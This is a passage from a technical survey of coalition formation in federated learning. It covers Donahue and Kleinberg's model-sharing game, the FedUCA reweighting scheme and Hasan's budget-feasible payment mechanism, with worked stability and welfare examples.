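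Ray Chaudhury and colleagues also show why the factor is unavoidable with a single shared model. Suppose the $n$ clients have conflicting needs, so that their utilities from any one model add up to 1, and a model made for one client alone gives that client the full 1. Any shared model then gives at least one client $1/n$ or less. If clients can leave, such a federation will break up without payments, and the clients may do better in several smaller coalitions.

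## Choosing whom to share a model with: Donahue and Kleinberg's model-sharing game

Suppose several hospitals want to predict how well a procedure will work for a patient. Each fits a regression to its own records, and a hospital that rarely performs the procedure gets an unreliable model. Averaging that model's parameters with those of other hospitals would reduce the noise. But the others treat different patients and may perform the procedure differently, so the average would be somewhat wrong for everyone. Each hospital has to decide whom to share a model with, and it needs partners who want to share with it.

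Donahue and Kleinberg turn this example into a hedonic game with no payments and no leader who moves first. Each client wants only a low expected error on its own data. It knows how much data every client has and two numbers that describe the whole population of clients, but it doesn't know whether its own patients are typical.

### The error of a shared model

In the simplest version, each client estimates a single number, such as the average recovery time of its patients. Client $j$ has $n_j$ examples scattered around its true value $\theta_j$. Let $\mu_e$ be the variance of a client's examples around its true value, averaged over clients, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the true values across clients. A client that trains alone has an expected squared error of $\mu_e/n_j$.

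The members of a coalition average their estimates, weighting each by its number of examples, as in federated averaging. Donahue and Kleinberg call this uniform federation, because all members use the same model. If the coalition holds $N$ examples in total, client $j$'s expected error is

$$\text{err}_j = \frac{\mu_e}{N} + \sigma^2\left[\left(1-\frac{n_j}{N}\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j}\left(\frac{n_i}{N}\right)^2\right]$$

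where the sum runs over the other members. The first term is the noise that remains after pooling $N$ examples. The second is the price of sharing with clients that differ. Even with no noise, the shared model would equal a weighted average of the members' true values, and its distance from $\theta_j$ would be a sum in which $\theta_j$ has the coefficient $(N-n_j)/N$ and every other $\theta_i$ has the coefficient $-n_i/N$. The true values are independent, so the variance of that sum is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. A client with a large share of the data has a small $N-n_j$, so the model stays close to its own true value.

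### Three hospitals

Let $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and suppose there are three hospitals, A, B and C. The table gives their errors, in that order, for three sets of sizes.

| Partition | Sizes 5, 5, 5 | Sizes 5, 5, 25 | Sizes 25, 25, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0.400 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| A and B together | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.400 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 |
| B and C together | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.72, 0.389 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 |
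| All together | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.408 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

With 5 examples each, every hospital has its lowest error in the grand coalition, so that is the only stable partition under Nash, individual or core stability. With 25 each, every hospital does best alone, so the only stable partition is the one with no sharing.

In the middle case, C prefers to share with exactly one small hospital. One partner's 5 examples reduce C's error from noise by more than they add in bias, but 10 examples from two different hospitals do not. A and B prefer each other to C, because C's 25 examples would dominate any model they shared with it. If all three start together, C leaves, because its expected error is 0.400 alone and 0.408 in the group. If B and C start together, B leaves to join A. If all start alone, A and B pair up. The only stable partition, again under all three definitions, has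 A and B together and C, the hospital with the most data, alone.

### The size at which sharing stops helping

If a coalition has $M$ clients with $n$ examples each, then $N = Mn$ and the error simplifies to

$$\frac{\mu_e}{Mn} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\sigma^2 \;=\; \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{\mu_e}{n} - \sigma^2\right)$$

For clients of equal size, this matches the error curve that SWAN uses when clients may buy a model. If $n < \mu_e/\sigma^2$, the bracket is positive and the error falls with every extra member, so all clients prefer the grand coalition. It is the only core-stable partition, because from any other partition the clients would all gain by forming it. If $n > \mu_e/\sigma^2$, the error rises with every extra member, so each client does best alone and any coalition breaks up. If $n = \mu_e/\sigma^2$, the error is $\sigma^2$ in every partition, so all partitions are core-stable.

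In the example, the threshold is 10 samples. The bracket compares two estimates of a client's true value. The client's own data give an error of $\mu_e/n$, and the exact average of all clients' true values, which a very large coalition would produce, gives an error of $\sigma^2$.

### Small and large clients

When clients come in two sizes, everyone trains alone if both sizes are above this threshold, and the grand coalition is core-stable if neither is.

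Preferences are more complicated when the small clients are below the threshold and the large ones are above it. A large client gains from a few small partners but loses from many, as C did. Small clients always gain from more small partners, but a single large partner can hurt them even when several would help. When one client with 25 examples joins A and B, their error rises from 1.5 to 1.55. If a second client of that size joined, their error would fall to 1.36, because the two large clients' peculiarities partly cancel out. The large clients would each have an error of 0.69, far above the 0.4 they can get alone, so they would not stay.

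Some hedonic games have no stable partition, but Donahue and Kleinberg prove that an individually stable one always exists in this game. Their construction puts all the small clients together, then finds the largest number of large clients that could join them without doing worse than they would alone. If the small clients are no worse off with these large clients, the two groups form one coalition and the remaining large clients train alone. Otherwise, the small clients stay together and every large client trains alone.

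This partition can fail to be core-stable. In Donahue and Kleinberg's counterexample, $\mu_e$ is 100, $\sigma^2$ is 1, and there are 70 small clients and at least seven large ones. The errors they report correspond to 11 examples per small client and 106 per large one. Three large clients join the small ones. A fourth stays out because its error would be 0.9437 in the coalition, compared with 0.9434 alone. But 68 of the small clients and four of the large ones that train alone could form a new coalition that lowers the error of all 72, by about 0.2% for the small clients and 0.03% for the large ones. Real hospitals are unlikely to reorganise for such small gains, but the definition of the core counts any gain. Donahue and Kleinberg leave open whether a core-stable partition always exists when clients can have any sizes.

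### Letting each client adjust the model

In coarse-grained federation, each client combines its own parameters, with weight $w_j$, and the shared ones, with weight $1-w_j$, and chooses $w_j$ to minimise its error. The best $w_j$ is always less than 1, so every client uses the shared model to some extent. If a client that uses only its own model moves a small weight $\delta$ to the shared one, the noise falls by an amount proportional to $\delta$, whereas the error from differences between clients rises only in proportion to $\delta^2$, so the client gains when $\delta$ is small enough.

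So no client gains by leaving the grand coalition to train alone, and the grand coalition is individually stable for any mix of sizes. When all sizes are equal, it is also the only core-stable partition, even above the threshold.

In fine-grained federation, each client puts a separate weight on every member's model. The table compares the errors in the grand coalition under all three methods, again with $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

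| Client | Alone | Uniform | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 examples, partners with 5 and 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 examples, partners with 5 and 25 | 2 | 1.55 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 25 examples, partners with 5 and 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 25 examples, partners with 25 and 25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Coarse-grained federation can still give a group a reason to break away. Suppose three clients have 30 examples each and a fourth has 300. Under uniform federation, all four would train alone, because each has more than the threshold of 10 examples.

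| Partition | Error of each small client | Error of the large client |
|---|---|---|
| All alone | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| Small clients together, large one alone | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All together | 0.280 | 0.0326 |

In the grand coalition, all four clients do better than they would alone, so it is individually stable. But the grand coalition is not core-stable, because the three small clients could each reduce their error from 0.280 to 0.278 by leaving together. The large client would then want to rejoin them, but they would refuse. The resulting partition is core-stable but not Nash-stable, because the large client would rejoin if anyone could enter a coalition. More generally, with two sizes of client, the grand coalition is core-stable if the small clients strictly prefer it to a coalition of their own. If they don't, a partition with the small clients in one coalition and the large ones in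 another is core-stable.

The small clients want to leave because the large client has 77% of the weight in the shared model. They can reduce the weight of the whole shared model but not of the large client alone. Fine-grained federation lets each client weight every other client's model separately. The best weight on another client's model is proportional to $1/(\sigma^2 + \mu_e/n_k)$, where $n_k$ is that client's size, so each small client gives the large client's model only 1.29 times as much weight as another small client's. Each small client's error in the grand coalition then falls to 0.269.

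With the best fine-grained weights, the grand coalition is always the only core-stable partition. A client in the grand coalition can reproduce its model from any smaller coalition by giving the clients outside it zero weight, so it can't do worse. Since the best weights are all positive, leaving anyone out makes the client strictly worse off. However, the server has to keep every client's model separate and build a different combination for each client, which is feasible for a dozen hospitals but hardly for a million phones.

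### The best partition

A stable partition may still be a poor one for patients as a whole. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, return to uniform federation and measure this loss. They minimise the sum of the clients' errors, each multiplied by the client's number of examples, so that every patient counts equally. For a partition into coalitions $C$ with $N_C$ examples each, this cost is

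$$\sum_C \left[\mu_e + \frac{\sigma^2}{N_C}\Bigl(N_C^2 - \sum_{i \in C} n_i^2\Bigr)\right]$$

Each coalition adds $\mu_e$ of error from noise, however much data it holds, so merging two coalitions reduces this error by $\mu_e$. The second term is the error from differences between members, which is zero for a lone client.

Leaving every client alone can have an arbitrarily higher total cost than putting them all in one coalition, and the reverse is also true. With $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, 100 clients with one example each have a total cost of 1,000 alone and 109 together. If each has 100 examples, the total cost is still 1,000 alone but 9,910 together.

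The number of possible partitions is enormous, but a simple procedure finds the best one. It starts with every client alone, then adds clients to a single coalition from smallest to largest, stopping at the first client whose error would rise if it joined. The best partition therefore needs at most one coalition of several clients, made up of the smallest, with all other clients alone.

The proof uses the fact that a lone client gains by joining a coalition exactly when its joining lowers the total error, weighted by examples, even though a newcomer also changes the errors of the existing members. If a client with $n_j$ examples joins a coalition with $N$ examples, its own weighted gain is exactly $N/(N+n_j)$ of the total gain, and the existing members together receive the rest. The client's gain and the total gain therefore always have the same sign, although an individual member may lose,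 as C would if A joined B and C.

Three further facts turn this into a proof:

- Replacing a coalition member with a smaller client that was training alone lowers the cost.
- If a client would rather train alone than be in a given coalition, so would any larger client.
- Merging two coalitions, then releasing the largest clients for as long as they want to leave, never raises the cost.

These steps turn any partition into the one the procedure finds, and none of them raises the cost, so no partition has a lower cost than the procedure's.

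The link breaks when a client moves from one coalition to another, because the coalition it leaves also loses. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with 1, 8 and 15 examples, again with $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Partition | Error, 1 example | Error, 8 examples | Error, 15 examples | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 10 | 1.250 | 0.667 | 30 |
| 8 and 15 together | 10 | 1.285 | 0.677 | 30.435 |
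| 1 and 15 together | 2.382 | 1.250 | 0.633 | 21.875 |
| 1 and 8 together | 2.691 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 21.778 |
| All together | 1.837 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 21.917 |

The optimum puts the two smaller clients together, but the smallest client prefers to pair with the largest, which is willing to accept it. The client with 8 examples is left alone and would not join them, since its error would rise from 1.250 to 1.253. This partition is the only individually stable one, so the price of anarchy is 21.875/21.778, or 1.0045.

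### A bound of nine

In general, the error of the worst individually stable partition is at most nine times the optimum. To prove this, Donahue and Kleinberg compare the highest error each client could have in a stable partition with the lowest it could have in any partition. No client in a stable partition does worse than it would alone, so its error is at most $\mu_e/n$, where $n$ is its number of examples. The lowest possible error depends on which size range the client falls in. The table uses $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so the boundaries between ranges are 5.5 examples, or $(\mu_e+\sigma^2)/(2\sigma^2)$, and 1.11 examples, or $\mu_e/(9\sigma^2)$.

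| Client | Highest error if stable | Lowest possible error | Ratio at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5.5 examples | $10/n$ | $5/n$ | 2 |
| From 1.11 to 5.5 examples | $10/n$ | 1 | 9 |
| Fewer than 1.11, with at least 3.33 among its partners | 7.25 | 1 | 7.25 |
| Fewer than 1.11, with fewer than 3.33 among its partners | $10/n$ | 1 | No fixed limit |

The last row needs a separate argument because a client with almost no data can have a very large error. Clients this small gain so much from merging that a stable partition can contain at most one coalition of them, and that coalition's total error is less than $1.5\mu_e$. If any client has at least $\mu_e/(3\sigma^2)$ examples (3.33 here), that client's ratio has enough slack to absorb the extra error. If none does, the grand coalition is the only stable partition and also the optimum.

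The upper bound of nine on the loss comes from the threshold at $\mu_e/(9\sigma^2)$, where a client's error could be nine times higher alone than in its ideal coalition. The loss is far below this bound in the case where clients have 1, 8 and 15 examples. If every client has at least 5.5 examples, the same argument gives an upper bound of 2. If every client has at least $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ examples, every stable partition is optimal. If every client has at most $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ examples, the grand coalition is both optimal and core-stable, so the price of stability is 1, though worse partitions might be stable too.

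The upper bound also doesn't grow with the number of clients, whereas Blum and colleagues' price of stability can. Their clients can contribute less when others supply enough data, while Donahue and Kleinberg's clients always use all their data.

The result depends on counting every example equally. If the clients are phones and each owner should count the same, the unweighted sum of the clients' errors is a better measure. By that measure, the grand coalition becomes the optimum for the clients with 1, 8 and 15 examples. Its sum is 3.76, and the only stable partition has a sum of 4.27, 13% more. The proof of the bound of nine doesn't cover this measure.

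### Where the assumptions matter

Both papers are purely theoretical. Donahue and Kleinberg calculated errors from their formulas and trained no models, so their results are only as reliable as their assumptions.

Clients need to know $\mu_e$ and $\sigma^2$. Donahue and Kleinberg call this reliance fairly weak, because a client often needs to know only whether it has more or fewer than $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ examples. That is true when all clients are on the same side of the threshold, but otherwise the outcome can be very sensitive to the exact values. When A, B and C have 5, 5 and 25 examples, lowering $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 0.9 cuts C's error in the grand coalition from 0.408 to 0.396. C then no longer wants to leave, and the only stable partition changes from A and B together and C alone to the grand coalition. A federation could hardly estimate $\sigma^2$ that accurately. Even with 20 clients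 whose true values were normally distributed and known exactly, the standard error of the estimate would be about a third of $\sigma^2$.

The errors are also averages over all the values that clients' true parameters might take. A hospital with unusual patients would do much worse in a coalition than the formula predicts, and it might discover this by testing the shared model on its own records. *Model-sharing Games* groups clients only by how much data they have, without considering how similar their data are. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) starts from how well each client's model performs in each coalition. It looks for a partition in which every part of a coalition benefits from working with the rest and no alternative coalition would be better for all its members. The second condition is close to core stability.

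The method needs an exact formula for the error, because a bound can't establish which of two coalitions a client prefers. The formula for estimating an average also approximates the error in linear regression if each client has many more examples than the model has features. With 10 features, 25 examples and normally distributed inputs, the exact error of a lone client is $0.71\mu_e$, whereas the approximation gives $0.40\mu_e$. With 11 examples or fewer, the expected error isn't finite. The approximation is therefore worst for clients with few examples, which have the most to gain from sharing. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than a client has examples, so the thresholds don't apply to them directly.

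Sharing a model is also free in this game. If joining has a cost, a coalition may have to reach a tipping point before it can grow, as in the game that Hu and colleagues study. Suppose joining costs each of the three hospitals with 5 examples the equivalent of 0.6 units of error. The grand coalition is still worthwhile, since it cuts each hospital's error by 0.67, but a pair cuts it by only 0.5. If all three start alone, no hospital gains by joining just one other, so staying alone is Nash-stable, though it would not be if joining were free.

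Finally, clients must report their sizes truthfully, because the sizes set the weights. If A and B share a model with 5 examples each and A claims to have 10, A's error falls from 1.5 to 1.33. B's error rises from 1.5 to 2, the same as it would have alone, so B no longer gains from sharing.

### Keeping clients in by changing the weights

A server can also try to keep everyone in one federation by changing how much each client's update counts. FedUCA, which Yashwanth and colleagues published in May 2026, uses only this reweighting, without payments. Other designs, such as the one in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026), use payments to hold coalitions together.

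In each round, the server sends a client the shared model and the weight that the client's last update received. The client subtracts its own contribution to find the model the others would have produced without it. It then mixes that model with its own newly trained one, varying the share $r$ of its own model, and tests each mixture on held-out data. Accuracy is usually highest somewhere between $r = 0$ and $r = 1$. The client fits a curve of the form $-a r^2 + b r + c$ to these results and sends the server the three coefficients and the lowest accuracy it will accept. In Donahue and Kleinberg's estimation problem, this curve would be exactly quadratic. In tests with neural networks, the fit explained 83% of the variation on CIFAR-10 and 82% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

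The weights must add up to 1, so the clients compete for influence. The server minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls below the clients' minimum accuracies. It uses five sets of weights at once, gives each a random probability, and aims for each client's average accuracy over the five sets to reach its minimum. It then trains with the average of the five sets. Because the curves bend downwards, a client's accuracy at its average weight is at least as high as its average accuracy, which leaves a safety margin.

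Yashwanth and colleagues argue that this margin can satisfy clients when a single set of weights can't. But the average of the five sets is itself a single set, so a server that searched for one set directly could have picked it, with shortfalls no larger. Using five sets did raise participation on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 53%. The margin may protect against errors in the fitted curves. The five-set version also requires each client's weight to average to an equal share across the sets, which keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided.

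In the main tests, 10 clients (20 for CIFAR-100) with uneven mixes of classes trained for 100 rounds. Clients under federated averaging rejected the shared model whenever it did worse than their own on held-out data. The last column shows federated averaging when all clients had to take part in the first five rounds.

| Data | Participation, FedUCA | Participation, federated averaging | Accuracy, FedUCA | Accuracy, federated averaging | Accuracy with five compulsory rounds |
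|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53% | 11.3% | 66.9% | 16.6% | 47.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53% | 5.4% | 83.2% | 53.3% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 1.6% | 42.5% | 4.1% | 33.5% |

Federated averaging collapses because the first average of very different models is poor. Clients reject it, the server receives fewer updates, and the next model is worse. Five compulsory rounds close 31 points of the 50-percentage-point gap between the two methods on CIFAR-10, so most of the gap comes from this bad start.

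The comparison favours FedUCA in another way. Its clients decided whether to participate using their fitted curves, which are slightly optimistic, while the rivals' clients tested the actual shared model. When FedUCA's clients also tested the actual model, participation on CIFAR-10 fell to 40% and accuracy to 58%. Yashwanth and colleagues also applied one rule to all methods, based on a blend of the local and shared models' accuracy. FedUCA then reached 48.1% on the split in the table, against 47.1% for federated averaging with five compulsory rounds. Its lead was much larger on a split with less uneven classes, at 67.0% against 47.7%.

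On CIFAR-10, three practical personalisation methods related to coarse-grained federation kept only 1% to 11% of clients, although Donahue and Kleinberg's theory predicts that mixing should keep everyone in. The results differ because clients in these tests decide whether to take part by comparing the unmixed shared model with their personalised one, rather than comparing a personalised mixture with what they could do alone, as in Donahue and Kleinberg's game. Under the tests' rule, a better personalised model makes a client more likely to leave.

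Exaggerated minimums can make the federation collapse. When all clients overstated theirs by 5%, participation on CIFAR-10 fell from 53% to 40% and accuracy from 66.9% to 63.9%. At 10%, participation fell to 1.3% and accuracy to 10.8%, about the same as guessing. Yashwanth and colleagues suggest that this discourages exaggeration, since if one client expected to gain from it, all would do it and the federation would collapse. But a bad result for everyone doesn't stop each client from exaggerating, just as it didn't stop the two hospitals that each refused to contribute to a shared model. Yashwanth and colleagues do not claim that honesty is a client's best strategy, and they did not test one client exaggerating alone.

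## Paying clients so that coalitions hold together: Hasan's hedonic mechanism

A server that reweights updates can give one client more influence only by taking some from the others. A server with money can also pay clients to train with particular partners. In Donahue and Kleinberg's game, clients' preferences depend only on their expected errors, whereas payments let the server change whom clients prefer to train with.

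Hasan (2021), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning*, asked which ways of dividing a coalition's gain guarantee that a Nash-stable partition exists, and called the answer the Nash-stable set. The paper contained no experiments and ended by calling for some. In July 2026 Hasan published a new version of the theory, *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, which adds a test and corrects three mistakes:

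- The 2021 model averaged the updates of all clients, however they were divided into coalitions. A client's partners therefore had no effect on the model it received, so there was little reason to form coalitions. In the 2026 version, each coalition trains its own model.
- The 2021 paper assumed that if merging coalitions raises their total value, every client prefers the grand coalition. But the total can rise while a member loses. Suppose client 1 creates a value of 4 alone, client 2 creates nothing alone, and together they create 5. If they split the 5 equally, client 1 gets 2.5 and would rather be alone.
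- The 2021 paper treated a Nash equilibrium as a maximum of the game's potential function, which tracks every client's gain from moving. In fact, an equilibrium only guarantees that no single client's move can raise the potential. A partition that clients could reach only by moving together may have a higher one.

### Surplus, payments and what the server keeps

In the 2026 model, the server runs each coalition's model as a service and collects the income. A coalition $S$ creates a surplus of

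$$W(S) = B(S) - \Bigl(C_0(S) + \sum_{i \in S} d_i(S)\Bigr)$$

where $B(S)$ is the expected benefit from the coalition's model, $C_0(S)$ is the server's operating cost, and $d_i(S)$ is what belonging to the coalition costs client $i$ in computing, communication, delay and lost privacy. The server pays client $i$ a transfer $t_i(S)$, so the client's utility is

$$U_i(S) = t_i(S) - d_i(S)$$

The server keeps the rest, which is the retained surplus:

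$$R(S) = W(S) - \sum_{i \in S} U_i(S)$$

Suppose two clients train a model that brings in 10. Running it costs the server 2, and taking part costs the clients 1 and 3, so the surplus is 4. If the server pays them 2.5 and 4.5, each client gains 1.5 and the server keeps 1.

Budget feasibility requires the retained surplus to be at least zero in every possible coalition, not only those that form. The server therefore never has to withdraw an offer because clients have formed an expensive group.

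A client can also work alone. The server then runs a model trained on that client's data and pays the client exactly its cost, so the client's utility is zero. The server keeps the whole surplus $W(\{i\})$, which Hasan assumes is never negative. Clients in this game want only money, so a group of hospitals that owned the model and used it themselves would need a different division of the benefit.

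### Paying both members of a pair the same

Hasan's payment rule gives every pair of clients a value $v_{ij}$, which may be negative. Whenever $i$ and $j$ are in the same coalition, each of them receives the full $v_{ij}$ on top of its costs:

$$U_i(S) = \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} v_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij} = v_{ji}$$

The transfer is therefore $t_i(S) = d_i(S) + \sum_j v_{ij}$, where the sum is over the client's partners. In the two-client example, $v_{12} = 1.5$. Because each pair value goes to two clients, a coalition is within budget if twice the sum of its pair values is at most $W(S)$.

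This makes the game a symmetric, additively separable hedonic game. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that such games always have a Nash-stable partition. Clients' gains from the model are rarely symmetric, but Hasan's server uses payments to make their payoffs symmetric. Only these payoffs have to be sums over pairs, so the surplus can still depend on the coalition in complicated ways.

In the following example, clients 1 and 2 have a pair value of 4, clients 1 and 3 have 3, and clients 2 and 3 have −1. The potential $P$ is the sum of the values of all pairs that share a coalition.

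| Partition | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 together | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 together | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 together | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All together | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

If client 3 joins clients 1 and 2, its utility rises from 0 to 2 and the potential rises from 4 to 6. The two changes are always equal. Suppose client $i$ moves from coalition $S$ to coalition $T$. Pairs that don't include $i$ stay together or apart as before, so their contribution to the potential doesn't change. The pairs that $i$ formed in $S$ drop out of the sum and the pairs it forms in $T$ enter it:

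$$P(\text{after}) - P(\text{before}) = \sum_{j \in T} v_{ij} - \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} v_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is also the change in the client's own utility. The proof requires $v_{ij} = v_{ji}$, because otherwise a pair's contribution to the potential would have to depend on which member moved.

A partition with the highest potential must be Nash-stable, because any client that could gain by moving would raise the potential. Clients that move one at a time, and only when they gain, also reach a stable partition on their own, because each move raises the potential and so they can never return to an earlier partition. To choose a move, a client needs only the total of its pair values with the members of each coalition, which the server can supply.

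Any client can leave its coalition and work alone for a utility of 0, so no client in a Nash-stable partition gets less than 0. Nash stability therefore implies individual rationality, provided that a client working alone would actually get 0.

Without symmetry, a stable partition may not exist. Pagano and Schlenga (2026) note in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that some additively separable games have no Nash-stable partition, and some do not even have an individually stable one.

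### When members can refuse a newcomer

A newcomer changes the coalition's model and payments, so members may want the right to refuse it. When $i$ joins, the utility of each existing member $j$ changes by $v_{ij}$. The members therefore all accept $i$ if no $v_{ij}$ is negative, and one negative value is enough to block it.

In the example, clients 1 and 2 can now stay together without client 3. Client 3 wants to join them, but client 2 refuses because its utility would drop from 4 to 3. Client 1 won't leave to join client 3 because its utility would also drop from 4 to 3. This partition is individually stable but not Nash-stable. If everyone starts alone, the clients reach this partition whichever pair forms first, and their total utility is 8 instead of the 12 they would get in the grand coalition.

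Every accepted move still raises the mover's utility and the potential by the same amount, so the process always ends at an individually stable partition.

Neither version protects against a group leaving together. Suppose there are four clients, where the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) each have a value of 4 and every other pair has a value of −1. In the grand coalition each client gets 4 − 2 = 2. No client gains by leaving alone, because it would lose its good partner. But clients 1 and 2 could leave together and get 4 each, so the grand coalition is not core-stable. Splitting into the two pairs gives a total utility of 16, twice that of the grand coalition. The example also shows that a Nash equilibrium need not maximise the potential.

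### Why equal sharing can fail

Dividing each coalition's surplus equally can leave no Nash-stable partition, although it seems simpler and fairer and always uses exactly the available money. In the earlier example, where the clients have values of 4 and 0 alone and 5 together, client 2 gains 2.5 by joining client 1, which then gains 1.5 by leaving.

Caskurlu and Kizilkaya (2022), in *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, study games in which all members of a coalition get the same payoff. They prove that such a game always has a partition that is both core-stable and individually stable. One can find a core-stable partition by forming the coalition whose members get the highest payoff, then repeating this with the remaining clients until none are left. No member of the first coalition can do better elsewhere, so none would join a breakaway group. The same argument then applies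 to each later coalition.

Equal sharing therefore fails mainly when clients can join a coalition without its members' consent. If consent were required, client 1 in the example would refuse client 2, and the partition with both alone would be stable. But refusals can waste value, since the two clients would create 5 together and only 4 apart. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that the best core-stable partition can have a total utility up to $n$ times lower than the optimum, where $n$ is the number of clients.

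### Welfare and the server's share

Social welfare is the total surplus of all the coalitions in a partition. It has two parts, the clients' total utility and the surplus the server retains. Since each pair value goes to two clients, the clients' total utility is twice the potential:

$$SW(\Pi) = 2P(\Pi) + R(\Pi)$$

where $\Pi$ is the partition and $R(\Pi)$ is the retained surplus summed over its coalitions. Clients' moves raise the first part, but they take no account of the second. A client will move for a gain of 1 even if the server loses 10.

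This limits how much welfare can be lost. Let $\Pi^*$ be the partition with the highest welfare and $\Pi^P$ the one with the highest potential, which is Nash-stable. The clients' total utility in $\Pi^P$ is at least as high as in $\Pi^*$, and the server's share in $\Pi^P$ is at least zero because of the budget constraint. The most that can be lost is therefore what the server would have kept at the optimum:

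$$SW(\Pi^P) \ge SW(\Pi^*) - R(\Pi^*)$$

If the server keeps a fraction $\delta$ of the welfare at the optimum, the price of stability is at most $1/(1-\delta)$. If there are ten clients and the server keeps at most 0.1 from any coalition, the welfare loss is at most 1 unit, because no partition has more than ten coalitions.

The best stable partition is optimal if the server never keeps any of the surplus. This requires every coalition's surplus to equal twice the sum of its pair values, so a client on its own must have zero surplus. The server can't make this condition hold through its choice of payments, because the condition depends on the surplus itself.

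These limits apply to the best stable partition. Clients that move one at a time may stop at a worse stable partition, as the four clients in the grand coalition did.

### A stable partition that wastes a fifth of the welfare

Hasan uses a three-client example with two parameters, $\delta$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, to show that the limit of $1/(1-\delta)$ is nearly exact. When $\delta = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the pair value is 0.3 for clients 1 and 2, and 0.05 for client 3 with either of them. Client 3 creates a surplus of 0.4 alone, while clients 1 and 2 each create none alone.

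| Partition | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Server keeps | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 2 together | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 3 together | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 together | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All together | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Welfare is highest, at 1.0, when clients 1 and 2 form a coalition and client 3 stays alone. But client 3 earns nothing alone and can get 0.1 by joining the others, who each gain 0.05 when it does. The clients gain 0.2 in total and the server loses 0.4, so welfare falls to 0.8. The grand coalition is the only stable partition, so the price of stability is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Letting members refuse newcomers doesn't help, because clients 1 and 2 gain too.

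The limit for $\delta = 0.4$ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the example closer to this limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the welfare of the grand coalition falls to 0.62, but client 3 still joins because it gains 0.01.

The server causes the loss itself by paying client 3 to join a coalition where client 3 does harm. Hasan suggests choosing the pair values that have the largest weighted sum within the budget. With equal weights, that procedure picks the values in this example, unless the server has also set an upper limit on what a pair may receive. Clients 1 and 3 create 0.1 together and 0.4 apart, so a sensible limit for that pair would be negative.

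The loss also depends on assuming that client 3 gets nothing alone. If it could run its own model and keep the 0.4, it would not join the others for 0.1. The server would have to pay it at least 0.4 more than its costs, and no coalition with client 3 could afford that while still giving the others what they could get elsewhere.

### Unlimited losses

Budget feasibility puts an upper limit on what the server pays, but no lower limit. Suppose two clients create a surplus of 0.5 each when alone and 100 in total when together, and the server sets their pair value at −1. The payments are within budget, since twice −1 is less than 100. But each client would get −1 in the pair and 0 alone, so the only stable partition keeps them apart. Welfare is then 1 instead of 100, and replacing 100 with a larger number can make the ratio of optimal to stable welfare arbitrarily large.

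The server would have no good reason to choose −1 here, since any positive pair value up to 50 would keep the clients together and stay within budget. The example shows that a scheme can be stable and within budget but still useless, and that the server needs pair values that reflect the actual surplus from cooperation.

### Why the best partition is hard to find

A computer can check all 15 partitions of four clients, but finding the partition with the highest potential quickly becomes impractical as the number of clients grows. The problem is equivalent to correlation clustering, in which each pair of items is labelled as belonging together or apart, with a weight for how much the label matters, and the aim is to satisfy labels with as much total weight as possible. *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010) used this connection to show that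 maximising the players' total utility is NP-hard, even with symmetric values, so no efficient method exists for every case unless P = NP.

García-Soriano and Miyauchi (2026), in *Hermite Brings a Laptop*, give an efficient approximation algorithm whose clustering respects at least 78.18% of the weight that the best clustering respects. The previous best guarantee, from 2004, was 76.66%. They also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 80.2% if the Unique Games Conjecture, which is widely used but unproved, is true.

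Those percentages don't apply to the clients' utility. The weight that a partition respects is $P(\Pi) + C$, where $C$ is the total size of all the negative pair values. In the four-client example, $C$ is 4, so the two pairs respect a weight of 8 + 4 = 12 and the grand coalition respects 4 + 4 = 8. The grand coalition therefore respects two thirds as much weight as the two pairs but gives the clients only half as much utility, because $C$ is added to the weight of both partitions.

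Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025) study the clients' total utility directly in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*. They prove that for any fixed $\eta > 0$, guaranteeing a total within a factor of $n^{1-\eta}$ of the optimum is NP-hard, even if all pair values are −1, 0 or 1. This rules out almost any useful worst-case guarantee for large federations. But if the pair values add up to at least zero, an efficient randomised algorithm gets within a factor proportional to $\log n$ of the optimum.

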